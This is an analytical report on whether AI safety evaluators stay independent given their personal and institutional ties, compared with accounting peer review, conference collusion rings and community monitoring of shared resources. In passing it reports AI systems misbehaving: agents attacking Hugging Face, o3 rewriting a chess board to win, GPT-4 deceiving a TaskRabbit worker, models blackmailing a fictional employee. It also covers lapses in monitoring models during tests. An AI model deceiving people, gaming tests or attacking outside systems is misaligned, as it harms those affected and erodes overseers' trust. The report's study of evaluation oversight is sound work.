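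A company's official answers can leave out information an evaluator needs. According to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar did not mention these warnings, the lawmakers wrote. An evaluator who knew either employee might have heard about the problem earlier, while one who relied on the company's official answers might never have known to ask about it.

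Friendly contact can make an investigator's report too harsh as easily as too mild, even without any financial interest. Greenblatt had publicly called for an inquiry into the attack before METR hired him to help with it. He was also working to persuade OpenAI and other companies to preserve chains of thought, which the investigators relied on heavily to reconstruct what the agents had done. His prior views don't invalidate the findings, and his expertise was a good reason to hire him. But an evaluator who shares a cause with allies inside a company may be inclined to believe their version of an internal dispute.

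The disappearing messages also illustrate why private channels are difficult to regulate. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets and sources if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy evidence that could resolve a later dispute, such as whether the researchers kept OpenAI's secrets. Once messages are deleted, no one can use them to tell an honest warning from a promise to soften a report.

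Written rules could make some informal contact safe without requiring secrecy. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. It told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures, so employees know that talking to METR is part of their job. But the exception is significant, because the new designs that worried Balesni and Korbak were architectures. An employee who thought a new design would make a model impossible to monitor might not be allowed to tell METR why.

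OpenAI's terms for Apollo work the other way around, since Apollo's team must involve the company first if an employee isn't pre-approved. This lets the company protect trade secrets, but an employee who wants to contradict the official briefing has to tell the employer first. After the dismissals, some employees may decide not to contradict it.

Most of the evidence that the firings frightened OpenAI's staff comes from the people who were fired. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Their accounts are plausible, and they are well placed to hear of such fears, but they have an interest in the dispute. OpenAI says that many of its researchers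 continue to work productively with outside safety organizations. An anonymous staff survey run by someone OpenAI doesn't control would be better evidence than either side's statements.

### Missing records

Nobody has published a systematic map of the ties among AI evaluators. The known examples come from voluntary disclosures, staff pages, donor lists and news reports. METR appears in them often, partly because it publishes a lot and works on prominent cases. An evaluator with no reported ties may have fewer of them or may disclose less.

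Mapping every tie in a field of 36 organizations would take considerable work, because there are 630 possible pairs and each could be linked by any combination of staff, offices, funders and friendships. Job histories and grants are mostly public, so a researcher could collect them without anyone's cooperation. Close relationships are private, and people would reasonably object to a public list of their partners and friends. A confidential register could record these relationships for whoever assigns reviews.

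Even a complete map of these ties wouldn't show whether they change what evaluators report. To measure that, someone would have to give the same system to evaluators with and without ties to its developer, or send the same flawed report to its writers' friends and to strangers, and compare the criticism. No published study has done this for AI evaluators. The size and direction of the effect are therefore unknown, since a friend inside the company might make an evaluator more lenient or tell her where to look for problems.

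## What happens when evaluators review one another

Nobody has run such a comparison, so the most direct evidence is how AI evaluators have behaved when they examined one another's work or studied the same question. A second evaluator provides an independent check only if it chooses its own methods, sees the evidence itself and is free to publish a disagreement. There are few public examples, and most fail at least one of these conditions. Other professions have reviewed their own members for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

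### The UK institute's criticism of scheming research

The clearest case of evaluators challenging their peers came in July 2025, when 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized much of the published work on scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared that work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers recorded their animals' most impressive signs without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, eventually recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Funding for the field dried up after he published.

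Summerfield and colleagues thought scheming research was repeating these mistakes. Many claims relied on anecdotes, and studies often lacked a hypothesis or a control condition. Nobody had spelled out what would count as evidence of scheming, and researchers tended to describe their results in exaggerated language.

One of the UK researchers' examples was a study reporting that AI models often cheated at chess by hacking the game. The study counted some unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but those moves may just have been bad ones. The researchers accepted the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was only 8%.

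They also re-examined a famous story from 2023, in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a TaskRabbit worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher helped. The team that ran this test later became METR, which now lists the UK institute among its funders.

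The critics considered the closeness of the field a problem in itself. They wrote that a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" had produced most of the papers and had argued that superhuman AI could arrive soon, so groupthink was a constant risk. As far as the critics could see, none of the main studies had yet gone through formal peer review. They thought most AI safety researchers were sincerely worried and didn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but they thought this worry made it easy to read too much into a strange transcript.

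This was largely an independent check. The critics worked from published papers, so they didn't need a developer's permission or help from the people they were criticizing. The institute's researchers include cognitive and social scientists, who are less likely to share the habits of computer scientists. But because the critics didn't rerun the experiments, they could show only that the evidence for scheming was weaker than many people believed, not whether the same models would scheme in a better-designed test.

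Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects some of the replies. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, felt the critics had grouped his work with weaker studies, although they had credited his experiment with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who had worked on a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest, and the critics had written much the same. So the public dispute was mainly about how many studies had these faults.

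The dispute also showed why evaluators might prefer to settle disagreements privately, since opponents of testing may exploit public ones. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that the critique showed these tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

The institute published anyway, which shows that evaluators sometimes criticize each other. The case was easy in one respect, because the critics were judging research papers whose methods were mostly public. An evaluator that doubts a colleague's report on an unreleased model has less information to work with, and it also has more to lose if both depend on the same developer for access.

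### Joint investigations

Agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence when they worked together, as METR and Redwood did when investigating the Hugging Face attack and testing OpenAI's monitoring system. Each of these counts as one investigation. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony on the attack in September 2026, which METR published. Because METR was one of the investigators, any agreement between his testimony and the investigators' report would show only that METR's accounts were consistent.

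Joint work still has advantages. Unlike an outside reviewer with a redacted summary, a partner inside the team sees everything the lead investigator sees, including material OpenAI later redacts, and can catch a mistake before publication. But partners also hear each other's theories before they have formed their own. Once one of them proposes a reason the agents attacked Hugging Face, the other will probably read the remaining logs with that reason in mind.

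Two organizations could get more independence out of the same visit if each wrote down its conclusions before comparing notes and the final report listed the points on which they had differed. This would place almost no extra burden on OpenAI, which would not have to admit any more people. It would not protect against gaps in the logs, which would affect both teams equally, and it would help less if both teams delegated their reading to the same AI model.

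### The joint tests of the government institutes

The European AI Office and government institutes in nine countries belong to an international network that has published reports on three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the reports to establish who designed each exercise and who ran the models.

| Exercise | Led by | Other institutes that ran models | No documented runs |
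|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | None named | The other seven, whose roles the report doesn't describe |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. In the language tests, Singapore ran every prompt for all ten languages on its own platform. It also wrote the guide for labeling the answers and the software that calculated the scores. Kenya labeled and analyzed the Kiswahili answers. In the exercise on agents, Kenya contributed ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own rules.

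In these exercises, the institutes mostly divided the work among themselves. If Singapore's guide had classed a dangerous kind of answer as harmless, the teams that relied on it would probably have repeated the mistake across languages, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The reports present the exercises as a way to improve testing methods, though, and none of the members promised to audit the others.

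Parts of the exercises came closer to real checks. In the language tests, human reviewers compared their labels with the automated scorer's and disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15%. In the exercise on agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which AI model did the scoring, and was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The reviewers therefore caught errors in a tool that another institute had supplied, although they still applied that institute's definitions of harm.

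A few institutes went further and ran tests themselves. Japan and Australia did so in the language exercise. South Korea repeated some of the agent tests with different model sizes and randomness settings, and France tried another set of instructions for the scoring model. These tests come closest to back-checks because they could have shown that a result depended on the lead institute's choices.

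The language tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, so a developer's refusal, the obstacle evaluators usually complain about, could not have prevented a second test. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over the design of an evaluation from control over the computers and models it needs. Kenya gained some control over design between the two exercises in 2025, but no report documents that it gained any over computers or models. An institute without that second kind of control can object to another's result but can't test whether the objection is right.

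Reports tend to describe the leaders' work in more detail, and may have left out some roles. They also don't show whether an institute wanted to run models and couldn't. Canada, for example, is a rich country with no documented runs, and it may have chosen to specialize in translation and analysis.

### Peer review among accounting firms

No AI evaluator is required to let its peers inspect it. American accounting firms that audited public companies were required to do so until the early 2000s, which makes them the closest precedent. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes a system that covered about 1,200 firms, which together audited some 17,000 companies. Each firm had to have other accountants review it every three years, and the result was public.

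Firms had a lot of say in who reviewed them. According to Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, a firm could ask the profession's national institute to appoint a team, go through an association of smaller firms, or pick another firm. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews they studied, the firm under review had picked another firm to review it. Only 14 firms used a team that the institute had appointed.

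The institute worried about collusion, so it barred firms from reviewing any firm that had reviewed them. Hilary and Lennox found no violations in their sample. But the ban did not cover longer circles, in which firm A reviews B, B reviews C, and C reviews A. Every firm in such a circle still has some reason to want the custom of gentle reviews to continue.

Circles are unavoidable in a closed group. Suppose five large firms may be reviewed only by one another. If we trace from any firm to its reviewer, then to that firm's reviewer, and so on, we must eventually return to a firm we have already visited, which completes a circle. The same holds for any number of AI evaluators that accept reviews only from each other. A group can avoid this only by bringing in a reviewer whose own work nobody in the group reviews.

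Reviewers interviewed the firm's staff and read a sample of its audit files. This showed whether the firm had sound procedures and followed them, but did not directly test whether its audits had reached the right answer. Critics argued that a weak firm could hide its problems by improving its paperwork and coaching its staff. Reviews of a developer's safety case have a similar weakness if the reviewer never runs the model.

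The system had its worst reputation for reviews of the Big Five, the giant firms that audited most large companies. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, examined these reviews. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), relaying a Wall Street Journal article, says the staff wrote that the reviews often contained what they considered major mistakes, and that the final assessments often ignored them. Somebody had noticed the problems and left them out of the verdict, as would be expected if the firms were lenient with one another.

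The SEC never finished the staff's report. A spokeswoman said it "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001. Pitt had been a lawyer for all of the Big Five, but the Journal had no specific information that he had canceled the report. The public therefore knows of the accusation only secondhand. A reviewer might also have had a defensible reason for treating some of the mistakes as minor.

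The firms resisted scrutiny from anyone except one another. Their dues paid for the Public Oversight Board, which supervised their peer reviews. In late 1999, the SEC asked the board to examine whether large firms were following independence rules, such as the ban on owning shares in clients. Weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations, even though peer reviewers were already supposed to check each firm's controls on independence. In May 2000, the firms' organization refused to pay for the board's special examinations. The firms later agreed to narrower ones, but by January 2002 they still had not handed over documents the board had requested six months earlier, and the board voted to disband.

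### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

The most notorious review was Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, a rival Big Five firm, at the end of 2001. Andersen had audited the accounts of the energy company Enron, which announced in November that it would correct them for every year since 1997. Deloitte had just completed a routine review of Andersen when Enron filed for bankruptcy at the start of December, according to Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001). Deloitte decided to do more work before reporting. Staff of the oversight board followed the extended review and visited four more Andersen offices, including the Houston office that had audited Enron.

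Deloitte still gave Andersen a clean result after looking at 240 audits. It found reasonable assurance that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte did criticize how Andersen documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees. Deloitte had also carried out Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems.

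Part of the explanation is innocent. Peer reviewers assessed whether a firm had a good system for controlling quality, and a firm with a good system can still get one audit disastrously wrong. Reviewers could also miss the bad audit by chance. If a firm conducted 2,400 audits and its reviewer chose 240 at random, any particular audit would have a one in ten chance of being picked.

By December, though, everyone knew which audit had gone wrong, so chance can't explain Deloitte's final verdict. According to the oversight board, the extra work covered Andersen's policies, training and written guidance on the kinds of accounting that Enron now had to correct. This material shows what Andersen told its auditors to do, but not whether the Houston office did it. Deloitte may have reported its findings honestly but examined the wrong thing.

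Deloitte had reasons both to criticize Andersen and to go easy on it. A damning review could have driven Andersen's clients to rival firms, including Deloitte. But it would also have harmed the reputation of a profession that was trying to keep the right to regulate itself, and Deloitte would soon need a reviewer of its own. The oversight board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had also been an Andersen partner, though he had stopped being one 20 years earlier, in 1981. None of these accounts contains evidence that he, Deloitte or anyone else held back a finding.

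An AI evaluator could repeat Deloitte's mistake without wishing to protect a colleague. Suppose it reviews a peer's biology test and confirms that the team followed its protocol, trained its staff and documented its results. The review could be accurate even if the test had missed a dangerous capability. A headline that the evaluator had passed its peer review would then reassure people about the test's ability to detect dangerous capabilities, which the reviewer had never examined.

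### What the reviews told clients

Critics called the system incestuous, and the oversight board itself quoted the cynical view of it as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". Hilary and Lennox tested whether the reviews were worthless by checking whether clients ignored them. For reviews from 1997 to 2003, they counted how many public clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review.

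| Result of the review | Net change in clients over the next year |
|---|---|
| Clean | +3.5% |
| Passed, with significant weaknesses | −0.3% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | −6.8% |

Reviewers gave the public new information, some of it damaging to the firms that had chosen them. Two other findings count against the possibility that clients left the worst firms because they already knew those firms were bad. Review results had no significant link to changes in clients during the year before the review. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, but not to those they could have noticed already.

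This is strong evidence that peer review is not always a sham. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers were strict, because clients' behavior shows whom they trusted, not how much the reviewers left out. If every reviewer had been equally lenient, the worst firms would still have received the worst results and lost clients.

The findings also provide little evidence about the largest audit firms. Half of the firms in the sample had 25 people or fewer, at least half had no more than one public client, and three-quarters had no net change in clients. Hilary and Lennox excluded Andersen because its review had ended just as the Enron scandal was unfolding. A small firm could choose among hundreds of possible reviewers and would probably never have to review any of their close associates, whereas each of the Big Five had only four peers of similar size. AI evaluators that can work on unreleased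 models are small organizations, but like the Big Five, they have few peers.

After Enron, Congress moved reviews of public companies' auditors to inspectors outside the profession. *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (LSE Business Review, 2016) notes that people often see this change as trading accounting expertise for greater independence.

Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman pointed to a different loss in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010). The new inspectors' public reports listed faults in individual audits, but they did not rate firms overall and usually kept criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential. Clients had used peer reviews to choose an auditor, but Lennox and Pittman found no sign that they used the inspectors' reports this way. A more independent checker can therefore leave the public knowing less if the law or its own rules stop it from publishing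 its findings.

### Measured effects of ties

The accounting studies compare firms and reviews but do not cover whether the people involved knew each other. Yuyan Guan and colleagues examined this in *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* (2016), using data from China, where individual auditors sign the audit report by name, so researchers can find out where each auditor studied. They compared audits in which the auditor and a client executive had attended the same university with audits in which they had not.

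Auditors with such a tie were more likely to give a favorable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble. The companies with school ties were also more likely to have to correct their earnings downward later, so it seems unlikely that the opinions were favorable because a shared background helped auditors understand the company. These companies also paid higher audit fees. The study is observational, and executives who want a lenient auditor may seek out a fellow graduate, so the tie itself may not explain the whole difference.

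The study covers ties between a checker and the people it checks. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is an evaluator who tests OpenAI's models and has friends at the company. The study doesn't show what happens when two auditors from the same university review each other's work, which could be different because neither pays the other.

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examines a setting closer to review among peers. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists score other scientists' grant applications. A committee member is often the best judge of work close to her own, but she may also favor it because she wants her field to grow. Li set out to measure both effects in almost 100,000 applications.

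Li treated an applicant as close to a committee member if that member had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent and temporary committee members may know an applicant's field equally well, but permanent members have more influence on the decision. Li could therefore compare applicants cited by permanent members with applicants of similar standing cited by temporary ones. She judged the quality of an application by the research that later came out of it, including research by applicants the committee had turned down.

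Reviewers were better informed about work close to their own but also more biased toward it. The gain in information slightly outweighed the bias, so excluding every reviewer with a connection to the applicant's work could have made funding decisions worse.

Li measured intellectual closeness, not friendship. Her result supports letting a specialist in scheming review another specialist's test for scheming, even though both may overrate the subject's importance. It doesn't support letting someone review a former colleague or a housemate, because personal ties don't give a reviewer expertise. The balance between expertise and bias might also be different among AI evaluators, because an NIH committee has many members who can outvote a biased colleague, while a single organization often reviews an AI safety report alone.

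### Collusion rings in computer science

The best-documented case of deliberate collusion among peer reviewers comes from computer science, a field that trains many AI evaluators. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where people who submit papers often review other submissions. In a collusion ring, authors arrange to review each other's papers and praise them. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that the computer scientist Michael Littman described the practice in 2021, after three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of it. Other scholars then told him about similar behavior elsewhere in the field. He kept many details private, so outsiders can't verify how large the rings were.

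In a collusion ring, conference reviewers who have also submitted papers explicitly agree to review one another's work favorably. Authors submit their papers without names, but ring members tell each other their titles. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, so members hide their connections and bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts.

Honest reviewers disagree so often that a ring's inflated reviews don't stand out. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same tenth of its submissions. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. A single glowing review of a bad paper could therefore come from a friend or from an honest reviewer with unusual taste.

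Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, asked whether a conference could find collusion rings by looking for groups that bid on each other's papers unusually often. Because they had no confirmed examples, they took two sets of bids that they assumed to be honest, one mostly real and one largely synthetic, and altered some reviewers' bids to imitate a ring. The smaller set had 526 papers and 596 reviewers, and the larger had about 2,400 of each. The researchers then tried several existing fraud-detection programs.

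The programs did badly, even against a crude ring of ten people who bid on all of each other's papers. The best program's list of suspects overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average. Overlap here is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A program that listed five members of the ring and five innocent people would score 5 out of 15, or 33%, which is slightly better than the best program did.

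Subtler rings could escape every detection program and still get their members assigned to review up to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the first dataset, 54% of members had at least one of their papers assigned to a fellow member, compared with 35% in the second.

The main difficulty is that honest specialists also bid on each other's papers. If only a dozen people work on a narrow problem, they will all want to read each other's work. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of colluding reviewers, forms its rings from people who share expertise, and found that bidding patterns could not distinguish such a ring from a harmless research community. It suggests first estimating how much interest a reviewer's expertise would predict, then checking whether suspicious pairs end up reviewing each other and give scores that differ from everyone else's. Even then, it recommends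 using the result only to start an investigation.

A newer method examines how a group's reviews affect which papers succeed. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) reports that it finds both obvious and subtle rings without knowing their members in advance. It produces a short list of strong suspects and a longer watchlist for future conferences. The researchers still hope a real conference will try it. Until one does, nobody knows how many innocent people the watchlist would include, and a false accusation could ruin a junior researcher's career.

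These methods would all work poorly on AI evaluators. A conference produces thousands of bids and reviews, whereas a few dozen evaluators publish a handful of comments on one another's work each year. Nearly all the evaluators belong to the kind of small, specialized community that these programs wrongly flag as a collusion ring. If a statistical test flagged Apollo and METR for their frequent contact, the main reason for that contact would be that both study misbehaving AI agents.

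Conferences can instead make rings harder to form. In 2021, the organizers of AAAI, another large AI conference, banned assignments in which two authors review each other and limited how often reviewers from the same country judge a paper together. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to rule out longer circles as well. This is easier for conferences because they can recruit reviewers who have submitted nothing that year. AI evaluators would need outsiders for the same purpose, such as university researchers who don't publish evaluations. Evaluators could start by publishing a list of who has reviewed whom, which would let anyone look for circles without revealing developers' secrets.

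## Community ties in governance research compared with ties among evaluation staff

Auditors and conference reviewers who knew each other sometimes went easy on each other. But in several farming communities that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990), neighbors have policed each other for centuries, and knowing each other seems to have helped.

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as pastures, forests and irrigation canals, which many people share and can use up. Each user gains by taking a little more than the rules allow, but if everyone does so, the resource runs down. According to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), many scholars until the 1980s assumed that users could not solve this problem themselves and recommended private ownership or government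 control. Ostrom found associations in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines that had managed shared resources successfully for at least a century. Members of these associations, one of which had a history of more than a thousand years, did much of the policing themselves.

### Sharing a canal in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, get little rain and depend on canals from the Turia River. In May 1435, 84 farmers who used two of these canals met in a monastery to approve written rules on who could take water, who would maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay. Many of these rules were already old customs.

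In an ordinary dry season, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to its tail. Each farmer opens a gate when the water arrives and takes as much as the crops need, as long as none goes to waste. A farmer who isn't ready then has to wait for the next rotation.

This means monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Farmers whose turn is coming work near the canal so that they don't miss it, and from there they can see what the farmer ahead is doing. That farmer can also see whether anyone opens a gate early. Each would lose water if the other cheated, so each has a reason to watch and complain.

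The farmers also pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canals. The guards answer to a syndic, an official whom the farmers elect every two or three years. The syndic must farm land on the same canal, and so suffers from shortages like the other farmers. A syndic who distributes water unfairly can lose the job.

Serious disputes go to a water court, where the syndics of seven canals meet every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. They hear both sides without lawyers, in front of onlookers, and decide immediately. The syndics know irrigation very well, but the one whose canal is in dispute is closest to the parties and must take no part in the decision.

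Castellón, which had a similar system, kept books of fines that show how often people broke the rules. Officials recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Around 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances a year altogether, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. If the guards missed three out of four thefts, the real rate would still have been only 3.2%. The estimate is rough, and nobody knows how many thefts the guards missed.

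### Small fines

The rules in Castellón allowed high fines, but offenders usually paid a few pennies at most. The amount depended on how serious the offense was, on general economic conditions and probably on what the offender could afford. In a drought, stolen water could save a whole season's crop, so the fines alone can't explain why so few farmers stole.

Ostrom argues that most people will obey a rule as long as they believe that most others do too. Farmers don't want to wait for water while their neighbors steal it. A small fine reminds an offender of the rule and shows that the guards would probably catch other thieves. It also damages the offender's reputation among people they will deal with for the rest of their life. A harsh fine could do more harm than good if it turned a usually honest farmer against the whole system.

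Ostrom pointed out that monitoring also benefits the person who does it, because farmers who watch their neighbors learn whether they can safely keep obeying the rules themselves. Economists had thought of it as a burden that one person takes on for everyone's benefit, which leaves each person hoping that someone else will do it. In Castellón, the accuser also received a third of the fine. This reward could have encouraged feuds, but they were rare. In 1486, one quarrelsome man made five accusations of theft and faced 13 himself, and more than half of those 18 incidents were between members of the same two families.

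Ostrom used the term "graduated sanctions" for penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offense. Her clearest examples are Japanese villages that restricted when people could cut wood and grass on shared land. A guard might settle a minor offense by demanding cash or some sake. The village could also confiscate an offender's harvest, tools and horses, and the offender had to pay a fine to get the tools and horses back. In the worst cases, the village shunned or banished people.

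Ostrom thought that communities needed more than good reputations and shared values. People in all the communities she studied had both, and they still spent time and money on monitoring and punishment. AI evaluators have reputations and many shared values, but so far they have little that resembles the guards or the water court.

Even in these communities, guards sometimes kept quiet. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was breaking the forest rules, often by cutting trees at night. Inspectors who saw this said nothing because they sympathized with their neighbors and were confident that the problem was temporary and could not really hurt the forest. The forest survived, as they had expected. But during a severe drought in another village, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes for water, so all the men patrolled together every night and watched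 one another.

The villagers were lenient when the damage was small and strict when it was large, and they could tell the difference because they lived off the land they were protecting. AI evaluators often can't tell how much damage a colleague's mistake will do. An evaluator who overlooks one may believe it is harmless and not find out for years whether it was.

### Closed networks

In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, the sociologist James Coleman (1988) gave a more general account of how close ties can keep people honest. He treated relationships as a resource, which he called social capital. It includes the favors people owe each other, the information they get from acquaintances and the norms they expect each other to follow. He argued that obligations and norms work better when a network has closure, which AcaWiki's summary of the paper explains as the absence of gaps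 between people in the network.

Suppose Ana trades with Ben, Carla and David, and each relationship is worth 2 to her in future business. She can gain 3 by cheating Ben. If the three don't know one another, she loses only Ben's business and comes out ahead by 1. If they are friends, Ben can warn the others, and she loses all three relationships, worth 6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a closed network can deter cheating that no single victim could.

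The same network can deter criticism just as well. If Ana, an evaluator, gains 3 by exposing a mistake in Ben's report, but Ben's friends all stop working with her, she also loses 6. Closure helps a group enforce whatever norm it has, so it would make evaluators more careful if people in their field expect mistakes to come out, but keep them quiet if people there regard public criticism as disloyal. Coleman tested his ideas on American high school dropouts, so applying them to evaluators is an inference.

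A famous historical example of such a network is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the 11th century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports who could easily have kept the money. The economist Avner Greif studied the merchants' surviving letters and concluded that they controlled their agents without help from a state. According to *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (Klein, 2008), Greif thought they relied on close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect all of them to refuse to hire him.

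Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, disputed Greif's account. Greif answered the same year in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), which analyzed all the available original documents. He accused his critics of repeatedly citing lawsuits unrelated to trade and maintained that courts played only a marginal role. In the final version of their article, printed in 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie wrote that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition of merchants had existed. They argued that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, although some also belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped.

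The dispute is therefore about whether trust worked alone or alongside the courts. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders resembled Valencia's farmers, who knew each other well but also had a court. Only Greif's account gives much reason to think that AI evaluators could keep each other honest by reputation alone. Even in his account, the merchants who punished a dishonest agent were protecting their own money, whereas evaluators usually have no such motive for exposing a colleague's mistake.

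### How Ostrom's principles have held up

Ostrom's eight design principles summarize what the successful communities had in common. She called the principles speculative. She had chosen the communities because they had lasted, so the same features might be just as common among communities that failed.

Cox and colleagues therefore reviewed 91 later studies and took 77 separate cases from them. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. They also split three of the principles in two. In the table below, a case fits a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed.

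| Design principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to their contributions | 20 | 2 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Monitors are present | 50 | 13 |
| Monitors are users or answer to users | 35 | 3 |
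| Sanctions are graduated | 25 | 11 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| Governments respect users' right to organize | 35 | 16 |
| Local organizations belong to larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The most informative result is that communities failed less often when their monitors were users or answered to them. Ten of the 42 communities with monitors failed, compared with only one of the 28 whose monitors met that condition.

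Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference. In one, local users hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, and users did not supervise the guards' work. By the end of the study, people were starting to cut too much timber there.

Graduated sanctions did less well, since seven of the 20 communities that had them failed anyway. Some researchers doubt that close communities need sanctions. One study of water management in Zimbabwe found that villagers would rather spend time reaching agreement than punish each other.

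The review has some important weaknesses. Many of the original studies gave too little information about each principle, so the result for accountable monitors comes from only 38 cases. The review also can't prove that the principles caused success. For example, one study in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than others, apparently because villages hired guards after their forests had deteriorated. Reassuringly, though, studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as strongly as studies designed to test them.

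### How trust can help people cheat

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1985 that personal relationships are one of the main reasons people trust each other in business. We know more about people we have dealt with before, and they have a reason to treat us well if they want to deal with us again. But he also thought relationships could make wrongdoing worse than it would be among strangers.

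One reason is that trusted people get more opportunities to cheat. A stranger can't embezzle from a company, because nobody would let a stranger manage its accounts. Relationships also help people cheat together. Rigging bids or paying kickbacks usually takes several people, who have to rely on each other's silence, and participants tend to recruit people they already know. Strangers can cheat too, but mostly in small, unconnected ways.

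Diamond merchants illustrate both effects. They seal valuable deals with a handshake because news of dishonesty spreads quickly in their close community. But the owner of one diamond company invented sales to defraud a finance firm, with help from his accounting staff. When an employee began cooperating with investigators in 1982, he had her and her assistant murdered, and three bystanders who tried to help them also died.

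Even without colluding, AI evaluators who trust each other might carelessly skip checks they would insist on with a stranger, such as reading the transcripts behind a colleague's summary.

Granovetter admitted that personal ties are much more common in some parts of the economy than in others. Susan Shapiro argued in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* that this unevenness creates its own problems of social order. Most people who rely on AI evaluations have never met an evaluator, so they can't judge an evaluator's honesty from personal experience. The trust evaluators place in each other doesn't protect these people.

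### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in Indonesia that compared outside inspectors with local people as monitors of more than 600 village road projects. In some villages, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from the usual 4% to 100%. In others, he tried to get more villagers involved in monitoring the project. He measured how much money had gone missing by comparing each project's official cost with an estimate by independent engineers.

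Raising the share of audited projects from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, and the savings more than covered the cost of the audits. Involving more villagers had little effect on average. Olken found that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending.

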